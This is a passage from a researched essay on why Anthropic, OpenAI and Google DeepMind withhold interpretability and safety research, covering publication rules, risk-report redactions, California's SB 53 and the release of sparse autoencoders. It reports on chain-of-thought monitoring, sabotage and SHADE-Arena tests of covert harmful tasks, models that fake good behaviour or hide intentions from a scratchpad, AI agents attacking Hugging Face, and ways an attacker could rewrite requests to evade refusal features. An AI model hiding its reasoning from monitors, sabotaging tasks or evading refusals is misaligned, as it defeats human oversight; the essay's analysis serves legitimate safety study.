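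In at least three cases, Google asked researchers not to present its technology in a negative light. Shortly before one study of content recommendation was due to be published, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they did not have to hide the real challenges. Google declined to comment. DeepMind was then a separate company within Alphabet, Google's parent, so these cases do not show what DeepMind's own rules were.

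In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* on publication at Google DeepMind, citing current and former researchers, most of them unnamed. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to convince several members of staff before they could publish. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* puts the delay at up to six months and adds that the company blocked some papers completely, including those with sensitive information about Gemini or comparisons that made it look bad.

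Google DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily reports that the lab did so to avoid appearing "hostile". One unnamed researcher called being unable to publish "a career killer", and for some researchers the rules were a direct reason to leave.

The company, or at least its critics, had the transformer in mind as a precedent. Google's researchers invented and published it, and OpenAI built its models on it, as Márquez notes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it still shared a great deal of research with the academic world, but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

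Nicholas Carlini had published an account under his own name a few weeks earlier, in *Career Update* (2025). Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning models, had joined Google Brain in 2018 and was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish only because he was willing to force his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He blamed the company's leadership and praised the managers he worked with day to day.

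Carlini disagreed with the leadership about two things. He believed that research on security flaws should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn in a limited time, and that a scientific paper should not read like a press release or be hedged like a legal document. The second complaint recalls the review by lawyers and public relations staff that Google had introduced in 2020. Carlini chose not to publish the details of his complaints, so his post does not show which papers met resistance or who objected.

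Carlini also said that after more than twenty hours of conversations with people at every level of Anthropic, he understood that the company treats safety as research and publishes it, but keeps private its work on training the best models and designing products. This closely matches the division in *Core Views on AI Safety*. But he had not yet started the job, and he acknowledged that he had received assurances that another recruit might not get. He planned to stay for a year and then reconsider.

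Carlini worked on security, and ITdaily's summary of the newspaper report does not mention interpretability, so the interpretability team's own publications are better evidence of how the rules affect that team. Smith and colleagues posted their negative results on SAEs in March 2025, the month Carlini resigned. Those results reflected badly on a research method, which is less sensitive than a product.

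The team's 2026 posts are a better test. One showed Gemini misbehaving in tests that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could pass, the kind of comparison the company had reportedly been reluctant to release. Google DeepMind may have relaxed its rules since 2025, or it may apply them less strictly to safety researchers' forum posts than to formal papers. An embargo is hard to detect from outside because the date on a paper, as with Gemma Scope 2, may not be when the team finished it.

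In the autumn of 2026, a dispute arose over what Google DeepMind's staff may say in public. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, some contracts in Britain forbid employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned over Google's military work, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned for the same reason, told the BBC that people were "scared of retaliation".

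British law overrides such a clause when a worker reveals certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger in the public interest, but one employee thought the clause would still intimidate people. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. A few days later, Google said it had removed the lifelong restriction from new employees' contracts, but did not say whether it would change existing ones. Although the clause is not a rule about papers, it gives former staff a reason to stay silent or speak anonymously about how the company treats them, so it is less surprising that few people have given named accounts like Carlini's.

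### OpenAI

The opening post of OpenAI's alignment blog does not cover who approves a post or a paper. Several current and former employees have described their own experience, most of them around a 2025 forum discussion that began with a remark in Calvin French-Owen's post *Reflections on OpenAI*. The table lists the accounts that *On closed-door AI safety research* collects.

| Source | Position | Account |
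|---|---|---|
| Calvin French-Owen | Former employee | Most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished |
| Leo Gao | Researcher at OpenAI | Most research relevant to existential risk gets published |
| Steven Adler | Former employee | He met resistance to research that drew attention to existential risk |
| Unnamed | Former policy researcher | Approval takes more steps than it did a few years ago |
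| Unnamed | Former member of the technical staff | The Superalignment team was mostly free to publish |

French-Owen and Gao disagree less than they seem to, because they were describing different kinds of work. French-Owen had seen many people working on practical problems such as hate speech, political manipulation, self-harm and prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text that take control of a model). He thought OpenAI should do more to publish this work. Gao was writing about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. He agreed that most of the unpublished work was practical, and guessed that OpenAI valued putting things into products much more than writing papers.

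Gao also thought OpenAI did little research on existential risk to begin with, because it gave people few incentives to do it. If he is right, counting blocked papers would miss most of the company's effect on what gets published, since researchers would choose other subjects long before they asked for approval.

Gao and Adler disagree more directly. Gao wrote that he had never met resistance when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk, and Adler replied that he had met it on several projects. Gao then added that he had heard from people he trusted that OpenAI had probably blocked such work in a number of cases, and that he thought he had been lucky. He also described himself as far more willing than most people to ignore incentives, and expected fewer promotions and less respect as a result. Both accounts could therefore be accurate if approval depends on the project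 and on how hard the researcher is willing to push.

Two of the five accounts are particularly relevant to interpretability, because Gao was the first author of the paper on GPT-4's SAE and the Superalignment team included OpenAI's interpretability researchers. Both accounts describe considerable freedom, but the essay's writer warned that the Superalignment account might be out of date, since OpenAI has dissolved the team.

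The former policy researcher added that it was much harder to publish "a problem without also publishing a solution". The researcher was talking about policy papers. Wang and colleagues, who did interpretability research at OpenAI, later published an embarrassing finding about an internal version of GPT-4o, so OpenAI does not block all such results. But their paper also offered a remedy for the problem it studied, which would probably have made it easier to approve under the practice the policy researcher described.

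None of the five accounts covers the release of trained SAEs or other artefacts. Permission to publish a paper does not imply permission to release everything it describes. For GPT-4's SAE, OpenAI published only the paper and a partial viewer, and it is not publicly known who made that decision.

By October 2026 leading researchers had become powerful enough to influence company policy, according to 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026), a Russian summary of an Axios report. They are so few that a company risks a great deal by ignoring them, and at OpenAI they had helped move the company towards working with lawmakers on regulation. But OpenAI had also dismissed three employees for mishandling confidential information. The summary does not describe the information, so the dismissals may have had nothing to do with research papers,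 but they show that staff who disclose something without approval risk losing their jobs.

### Explanations for unpublished safety research

*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for a lab's decision to delay publishing important safety research for commercial reasons. It lists several motives that decision-makers might have. A lab might want corporate customers to think of it as the only safe choice, or it might expect stricter laws and want to be the first company able to comply. It might also wait until the public cares more about safety, when the same paper would do more for its reputation.

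Cost could be another motive for withholding research. Suppose a lab discovered a reliable way to stop its model from deceiving users, but the method doubled the cost of every answer. If the lab published the method and did not use it, critics would ask why. The lab could therefore have a reason to hide the discovery, even though it reflects well on its researchers.

Most unpublished safety research probably has more ordinary causes than hoarding, such as the effort of preparing a good paper and the belief that small engineering improvements are not worth writing up. The writer did not claim otherwise. Pressure inside a lab can also delay publication, because researchers may have to apply a result to the company's models before they have time to describe it to others.

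The writer also accepts some reasons for withholding research. One is that an interpretability technique might reveal ways to make a model more efficient, so publishing it could advance capabilities, as the reader who asked Olah about Hyena had feared. Another is that future models train on published research. A model trained on many descriptions of AI systems misbehaving might become more likely to misbehave, which the researcher Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". Someone in the OpenAI discussion raised a similar worry about a paper on models that fake good behaviour. Future models trained on it might learn not to write their real intentions in a scratchpad that researchers could see.

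The essay's best-documented case of hoarding comes from another industry. In April 2025 Sandhaus and colleagues published interviews with people who work on self-driving cars. The interviewees were reluctant to share crash data and regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The writer acknowledged that the comparison with AI labs is imperfect. A company must show that a self-driving car is safe before putting it on the road, so safety knowledge decides who reaches the market first. AI labs can release a language model without meeting such a requirement.

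Labs can also share research with one another without publishing it. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. One writer welcomed the agreement but noted that, from the public description, it did not seem to include techniques for making models safer. So it probably would not cover a new interpretability method unless the method revealed a threat.

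### Outside evaluators

The essay's writer also suggested that independent auditors could inspect a lab's unpublished safety research under a confidentiality agreement. By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let external evaluators work inside their companies, but to assess models, not to review research papers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

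Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, who said both companies were seeking strict control over the evaluators' publications as late as 5 October because they feared that reports could reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before would choose their own methods, reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports, but that it removed confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from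 publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

Earlier in the year OpenAI had changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on an incident in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and had removed non-public information, according to РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, a Russian-language account of the Reuters story. The researchers involved said their main conclusions had stayed the same. More than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent evaluations.

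These negotiations are not about interpretability papers, but similar questions would arise if an evaluator tried to verify one. Anyone who checked Anthropic's finding about Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, for example, would learn the model's dimensions. The evaluator could publish the result without those numbers, but a reader could not tell from the report alone whether the company had also asked for other changes.

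## Cases in which a lab stated its reason for withholding

OpenAI gave no reason for withholding its GPT-4 autoencoder, and outsiders know of Google DeepMind's embargo on "strategic" papers mainly from press reports. The labs have more often given reasons for withholding in work close to interpretability research, such as reports on how they built a model, decisions about showing a model's written reasoning, and safety assessments. The best-documented explanations come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

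### The design of GPT-4

OpenAI published the size of GPT-3, including its 96 layers, but not the size of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a transformer pretrained on public and licensed data and then trained with RLHF. It gives no further details of the architecture, hardware, training computation, dataset or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4.

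OpenAI gave competition and safety as reasons for withholding the whole list, without saying which reason applied to which item. Competition could explain every omission, as it could for Anthropic's later omissions about Claude 3 Sonnet. The safety reason is probably again the broad worry about helping others build powerful models. That worry applies to the same items, because information that helps a competitor build a model also helps anyone else who can afford to build one.

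The company still wanted to show that it could predict a large model's performance from small ones. It trained models with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation and fitted a curve to their loss:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the computation, a and b are constants fitted to the small models, and c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and it was accurate. The published chart gives each model's computation as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can check the shape of the curve but can't tell how much computation OpenAI used. Gao and colleagues later used the same kind of relative figure for their GPT-4 autoencoder.

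OpenAI disclosed a few details about the dataset where withholding them would have made its test scores misleading. It had included part of GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the training data. It had also accidentally mixed in parts of another test, BIG-bench, so it left that test out of its results.

OpenAI planned to give more details to outside advisers, who would help it weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The plan would fit either reason for withholding, because a few advisers bound to secrecy would be unlikely to help a rival or a criminal.

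The number of layers and the number of activations per token are both part of a model's architecture, so the 2023 explanation probably explains why the 2024 autoencoder paper omits them. It does not clearly explain the decision to withhold the trained autoencoder.

### The hidden reasoning of o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought is an intermediate stage of the model's work, but unlike activations, people can read it without special tools. OpenAI decided to show users only a model-written summary of it, and explained why in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

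Most of OpenAI's explanation concerns monitoring. The company wanted to be able to read a model's reasoning for signs that, for example, the model was manipulating a user. The reasoning is good evidence only if the model has not learned to make it look acceptable, so OpenAI decided not to train the reasoning to follow company policies or please users. Reasoning without that training may break those policies, and OpenAI did not want users to see it.

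The company then listed the factors it had weighed, including "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". It did not explain what it meant by competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison, who builds software on language models, took the phrase to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. He was "not at all happy" with the decision.

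Distillation is training one model on another's output. If a model works through a hard problem in 2,000 tokens and then answers "42", a rival with only the answer can teach its own model one fact, while a rival with all the tokens can teach it every step. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, notes that OpenAI later accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models to create the reasoning model R1.

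OpenAI's wish to monitor its models' reasoning explains why it leaves that reasoning untrained, but doesn't fully explain why it hides the reasoning from users. OpenAI could show them the text and still refuse to train on their reactions, although complaints about alarming passages might make that harder. The main motive isn't clear from the summary users see instead, because the summary both removes unsuitable material and gives rivals less to copy.

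Anyone who runs OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on their own computer can read all of the models' output, including their reasoning. OpenAI evidently did not consider raw reasoning too dangerous to release in every case. But both of its original concerns were weaker for gpt-oss. The people who download such models are mostly developers, who are less likely than ChatGPT's users to be upset by what they read, and rivals had less to gain from gpt-oss than from OpenAI's best models.

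OpenAI has since made monitoring part of its normal safeguards. Its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists monitoring as one of several layers of defence for AI agents, alongside safety training and tests of behaviour.

None of the three labs now shows ordinary customers the full reasoning of its commercial models. Anthropic and OpenAI provide summaries instead, which limited the comparisons Google DeepMind's researchers could make in their 2026 post on models that notice they are being tested.

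### Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. They describe the report as practice for an argument that Anthropic's policy will require for more capable models.

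Anthropic (2025) said it removed some passages from the public version either because they would directly increase the risk of misuse or because they would give away commercially sensitive information with too little public benefit to justify it. The company's technical staff could read the full text, as could METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions.

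METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined what Anthropic had removed from the report, whether its stated reasons were correct, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had removed relatively little and had marked each gap where it occurred. The missing passages covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research had progressed.

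METR found the redactions justified on balance. It agreed that the missing information fell under Anthropic's two grounds, but the only harm it described was commercial, in that the details would plausibly help competitors. It thought publishing the information would have had little benefit for transparency or safety, or would have done harm.

Only one group of redactions mattered to METR's conclusions. Anthropic argued in part that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that people had already used widely without serious incidents. To support this, the company had estimated the increase in "effective compute" between the two, a measure that combines the computation used in training with improvements in the algorithms. For example, if a company uses three times as much computation and better algorithms make each unit count for twice as much, effective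 compute rises sixfold.

Anthropic kept its estimate of the size of the jump to Opus 4 private, but published a threshold for later models. It would no longer assume that the report's conclusions held if a model's pretraining brought gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute over the previous model that the report covered. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note to the public version saying that it had shared an estimate with the reviewers. METR could not directly verify the figure, but agreed that it should stay private.

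The review also uncovered information that Anthropic had not deliberately withheld. METR asked whether training had put pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning, which OpenAI had wanted to avoid with o1. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledges that training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. METR received further details. Anthropic wrote that it had moved away from this kind of training in newer models.

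Anthropic checked METR's review before publication, as their confidentiality agreement required. METR considered this reasonable, given what it had seen, and understood that Anthropic would look only for leaks and not judge its conclusions. Anthropic made no changes. METR had also arranged to check Anthropic's written answers independently by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

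### Risk reports in 2026

Anthropic gave the same two grounds in its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and widened the commercial one to include "proprietary" information. In an April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also widened the misuse ground to cover text that would "increase" the risk of misuse. The earlier reports had required a direct increase.

The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, each with a footnote that stated the reason. Readers could therefore see for each passage whether Anthropic was claiming a commercial reason or a hazard. The reviewers checked the labels in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026):

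| Anthropic's label | Redactions | METR's comment |
|---|---|---|
| "Intellectual property protection" | 4 | Appropriate, though one passage was commercially sensitive without containing intellectual property |
| "Public safety reasons" | 1 | The label should also have mentioned operational security |

METR's comment on the second label suggests that Anthropic made that redaction partly to protect its operations. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. It added that Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions, and METR's main doubts concerned evidence that Anthropic had published.

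Anthropic also told METR things that it had never put in the report, so these did not show up as redactions. METR did not judge whether each should have been included, but it made a few of them public. One concerned SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can secretly carry out a harmful task while doing ordinary work. Anthropic said that the experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide such tasks, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in the other experiments.

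METR reviewed a draft from February and a revised draft from March. METR (2026) includes both reviews and a list of differences, so outsiders can see how METR's opinion changed as Anthropic supplied more information.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an account of a pilot assessment, METR acknowledged that it had set a fairly high bar for objecting to companies' redactions. An assessor's silence about a redaction is therefore weaker evidence that the redaction was justified than its explicit approval would be. METR also acknowledged that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stood by its conclusions but asked for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public.

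According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the August 2026 report was 186 pages long, and these reports come out every three to six months. Anthropic's updated policy, as summarised by Webull, a share-trading platform, requires the company to disclose any redactions and lets it divide the review of the full text among several outsiders. Dividing the review limits how much any one reviewer learns, but it may also mean that no outsider can vouch for the whole document.

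Anthropic also had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review the draft. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model finished in 24 minutes and began its review by acknowledging its conflict of interest. The model apparently had wider access than METR described having in 2025, but Anthropic had trained it and chose to publish its answer.

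The August report contained plenty that could embarrass Anthropic. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) has headings on agents that ran without monitoring and had access to sensitive resources, on a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour, and on grading that had again put considerable pressure on written reasoning. These disclosures are some evidence that Anthropic was not using redactions mainly to protect its reputation.

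### California's rule on redactions

In September 2025, a month before Anthropic published its first sabotage report, California adopted a law that includes rules on redaction. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the results.

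The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lets a company redact these documents only when one of five grounds makes it necessary. The right-hand column gives hypothetical examples from interpretability research.

| Permitted ground | What a lab might redact |
|---|---|
| The company's trade secrets | The number of activations per token |
| The company's cybersecurity | Where a monitoring system reads the model's activations |
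| Public safety | Texts that strongly activate a feature for nerve agents |
| US national security | Details of a test that uses classified information about weapons |
| Compliance with federal or state law | Private messages among a feature's example texts |

The company must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the full text for five years. It may give less detail if the explanation would expose what the redaction protects. It may not redact text to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit.

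Anthropic weighed commercial sensitivity against the benefit to the public, while SB 53 allows redactions necessary to protect a trade secret, however useful the information would be. But the law's commercial ground is narrower, because not everything a company wants to keep from its competitors is a trade secret. If SB 53 had covered the document with the sensitive passage that contained no intellectual property, Anthropic would have had to show that the passage was a trade secret or find another ground for redacting it.

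The duty to justify each redaction should make it harder to combine commercial and safety reasons in one sentence, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A company could still claim both for the same passage, and the law does not require that anyone outside the company read the full text, as METR did. California's attorney general enforces the law, and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. In September 2026 the state also passed laws on AI auditors, but they do not require developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

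SB 53's redaction rule does not cover most interpretability research. It applies only to documents that a company publishes to comply with the section of the law containing the rule, and interpretability papers are not among them. Anthropic could therefore publish another paper like the one on Claude 3.5 Haiku and leave out the number of layers without giving a reason.

System cards are different, because the law lets a company include its transparency report in its system card. Anthropic's cards already contain interpretability results, and its argument about Opus 4.6 relied partly on "interpretability investigations". A company that redacted part of such a result in its transparency report would have to describe and justify the redaction. But the law requires only a summary of each risk assessment, so the company could leave the result out and have no redaction to explain.

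SB 53 also forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers more than the documents the law requires, so it could apply to an interpretability paper that claimed a model was safe but left out findings that suggested otherwise.

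## How the three labs differ, and how much commercial confidentiality explains

California's law does not require the labs to explain what they leave out of interpretability papers, so outsiders must infer most of the reasons from what each lab releases and withholds.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outlets | Its own *Transformer Circuits Thread*; system cards | Company website, conference papers, alignment blog | Technical papers; posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong |
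| Models studied | Mainly Claude | GPT-2, GPT-4, GPT-4o and small sparse models | Gemma and Gemini |
| Released for open-weight models | Circuit-tracing library, trained natural language autoencoders, trained lenses | Neuron explanations and SAEs for GPT-2; small sparse models with their weights | Hundreds of SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 |
| Released for production models | Feature viewers and attribution graphs | A viewer for 0.4% of the GPT-4 SAE's features | Test results and prompts for Gemini, but no trained SAEs |
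| Known review | Case-by-case decisions, with a formal infohazard review for difficult papers | Approval required, by a procedure OpenAI has not described | Approval from several members of staff; a reported delay of up to six months for "strategic" papers |

All three labs release far more interpretability work on models with public weights than on the models they sell. Google DeepMind could release the tools it built for Gemma without exposing Gemini. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* still described DeepMind's December release as the largest open set of interpretability tools. Anthropic has no open-weight model of its own.

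Some of the difference in openness therefore comes from the companies' products rather than their attitudes to publication. If Anthropic had an open-weight model related to Claude, it might well have published trained transcoders for it.

### Counting the papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted the three labs' papers on safe AI development from January 2022 to July 2024. They included a paper if the lab had published it on its website or if the first author listed the lab as an affiliation. They found papers by reading through the labs' websites and searching a preprint server for certain terms in titles. They then assigned each paper to a single category based on its title and abstract.

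Of the 80 papers, 19 (24%) were on interpretability, the second-largest category after training models with human feedback, which had 31. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of the interpretability papers, but in that passage they give the interpretability total as 17 instead of 19. The 17 may be left over from an earlier version, which they corrected because it missed some papers.

By these figures, Anthropic published more than twice as much interpretability research as the other two labs combined. But Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, commenting on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the count, estimated that the data missed about half of his lab's interpretability output. He listed two forum posts and five papers that were missing, though two of the papers count as interpretability only under a broad definition. Delaney replied that most of the papers had not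 come up in either search. The count included Anthropic's Circuits Updates because Anthropic's website listed them as papers, but Google DeepMind's comparable posts did not qualify. Adding Conmy's seven items to the five papers counted for the other two labs gives 12, the same as Anthropic's total.

Stein-Perlman calls counting papers crude because it ignores their quality and can miss valuable work that is not a paper. Counting would give Gemma Scope, with more than 400 SAEs, the same weight as a short Circuits Update.

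Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a later, broader count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, covering papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They divided each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Google and DeepMind together had 969 papers, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations each, Anthropic's 131 and Google DeepMind's 72.

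Finke's *How much of AI labs research is safety* covers 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, up to 2025. Finke had a Gemini model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The share of safety work fell clearly over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. A reader pointed out that the data left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which contains much of its safety research.

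Another reader objected that labs publish little of their research on making leading models more capable, so the safety share of their published work means little. Suppose a lab has 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects, and publishes ten of each. Safety would make up 50% of its published projects but only 20% of all its projects.

Interpretability has also become a smaller part of safety research overall. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on robustness, defence, capability control and threats rose from 18% to 60%. If interpretability fell as a share of one lab's papers over those years, the lab could have been following the field.

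### What each reason predicts

Counts of published papers cannot show why other work is missing. But we would expect a lab to behave differently depending on which of the four possible reasons it had for withholding work.

| Reason | Does the same method appear for an open-weight model? | Does a delay have a fixed end? | Does the lab block unflattering results? | Can outsiders see the item under a confidentiality agreement? |
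|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of harm | No, if the method itself is dangerous | No, it lasts as long as the danger | Only if they are also dangerous | Yes, a few trusted people |
| Commercial confidentiality | Yes, unless the method itself gives an advantage | Often, because a lead wears off | Only if they reveal a secret or damage a product | Yes, unless they work for a competitor |
| Reputation or legal exposure | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely, because a reader could become a critic or a witness |
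| Effort | At least as often as for a production model | No, because nobody has scheduled the work | No more than other results | Yes, if someone prepares it for them |

All three labs published their methods along with tools that run on open-weight models, so none of them can have thought these methods too dangerous to share. This is the clearest result of comparing open-weight and production models.

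The danger might still lie in the larger model, but a lab worried about direct misuse would have most reason to withhold SAEs for open-weight models, because outsiders can switch off a refusal feature only in a model whose weights they have. Instead, the labs released those SAEs and withheld the ones for models whose activations outsiders cannot edit.

Gemma is less capable than Gemini, so a Gemma model without refusals would do less harm. This gives the hazard explanation some support, since it is a good reason to be relaxed about tools for small models, but it doesn't explain what harm an SAE could do if the model itself stayed private.

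The comparison covers only methods that outsiders know about. If a lab judged a method too dangerous to publish for any model, it would probably not mention the method at all.

There is less evidence about delays. Security researchers often wait until a company has fixed a flaw before they describe it, rather than waiting for a set period. Google DeepMind's reported embargo of up to six months looks more like an attempt to protect its lead over competitors. The reports don't establish whether the embargo applied to interpretability papers.

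Many omissions seem to be indefinite. Anthropic reissued the Claude 3 Sonnet paper in May 2026, two years after it first appeared and after the company had released several newer Sonnet models. The old model's dimensions were probably worth little to a competitor by then, but Anthropic still did not release the SAEs. It may use similar dimensions in newer models, or it may not have thought the release worth the work.

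All three labs have disclosed embarrassing results, so they do not block everything that could harm their reputations. OpenAI's researchers reported that an internal version of GPT-4o had recommended suicide, Google DeepMind's researchers showed Gemini failing tests that rival models passed, and Anthropic disclosed that some of its agents had run without monitoring. However, Google requested a "positive tone" in 2020, Google DeepMind reportedly blocked unfavourable comparisons with rival models, and Steven Adler described resistance at OpenAI, which suggests that reputation does affect what the labs publish. Published results are much easier to find than blocked ones, so the embarrassing disclosures cannot show whether reputation is the labs' main reason for withholding results.

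A lab that withholds material to protect its reputation has the most reason to refuse even a reader who has promised confidentiality. Anthropic let METR read the full text of its sabotage reports and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions, so reputation was probably not the main motive for the redactions. This test can't be applied to interpretability tools, because none of the three labs has announced sharing a production model's SAE on such terms. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes giving academic and independent researchers closer access to leading models, perhaps under an agreement between a university and a company. Strauss and colleagues write that existing academic partnerships usually limit access tightly and require the company's approval to publish.

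### The GPT-4 autoencoder, piece by piece

OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, which the company withheld without giving a reason, shows how the explanations apply to a single item. A full release would have included the SAE's weights, the activations, the model's width (the number of activations per token) and the training data, each useful to different people.

The SAE described by Gao and colleagues has two directions for each of its 16 million features, and each direction is a list of numbers as long as GPT-4's width. Suppose, for illustration, that this width is 5,000. The SAE would then contain about 2 × 16 million × 5,000 = 160 billion weights. A competitor could find the width by dividing the total number of weights by the 32 million directions, without understanding what any of the weights do.

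OpenAI could not easily have hidden the width by adding extra numbers to each direction. For example, if a model had a width of two and its developer added a third number to each direction, equal to the sum of the first two, the directions (1, 2) and (4, 1) would become (1, 2, 3) and (4, 1, 5). Anyone who compared a few directions would notice the pattern. More complicated methods leave similar patterns, which standard software can detect unless the developer also adds enough noise to make the SAE less accurate.

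The SAE's weights alone would be almost useless to a criminal, who would have millions of unlabelled directions and no activations to apply them to. Someone who had also stolen GPT-4 could use the SAE to look for features involved in refusals, but they could probably remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model anyway. The SAE would therefore save them some work without making much more harm possible.

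A competitor could learn more from recorded activations. They also reveal the width, and a rival could train its own model to reproduce them along with GPT-4's answers. For each word GPT-4 chose, the activations would add 5,000 numbers about how it got there, at the width assumed here. It is uncertain whether this would work better than ordinary distillation, since the rival's model would be a different size and OpenAI studied only one layer. A full set for the 40 billion training tokens would take up about 400 terabytes at two bytes per number, but OpenAI could have released a sample.

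The risk of misuse depends mainly on who chooses the texts. A fixed set of activations would show which of its texts had activated features for harmful requests, and an attacker might learn a little from the pattern. A service that computed activations for any text, as Neuronpedia does for Gemma, would help an attacker much more, because they could rewrite a request until the features for harm stopped activating before sending it to ChatGPT. The attempt might still fail, because those features may not control the refusal. The hazard is plausible, but OpenAI could have avoided it by releasing the SAE without such a service.

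The width matters to competitors because doubling it roughly quadruples the number of weights in a standard transformer with a fixed number of layers. The width alone would not reveal the size of GPT-4, whose number of layers is also secret, and the model was already 15 months old when the SAE paper appeared. But newer OpenAI models might have had a similar design. With OpenAI's prior approval, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an outsider could work out the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo by querying it. They published the widths of only two older models, deleted the data from the attack, and reported that OpenAI had since changed its interface to make the attack harder. OpenAI evidently thought such information worth protecting. Knowing the width would help a criminal very little, although any detail about a model might be useful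 in some later attack.

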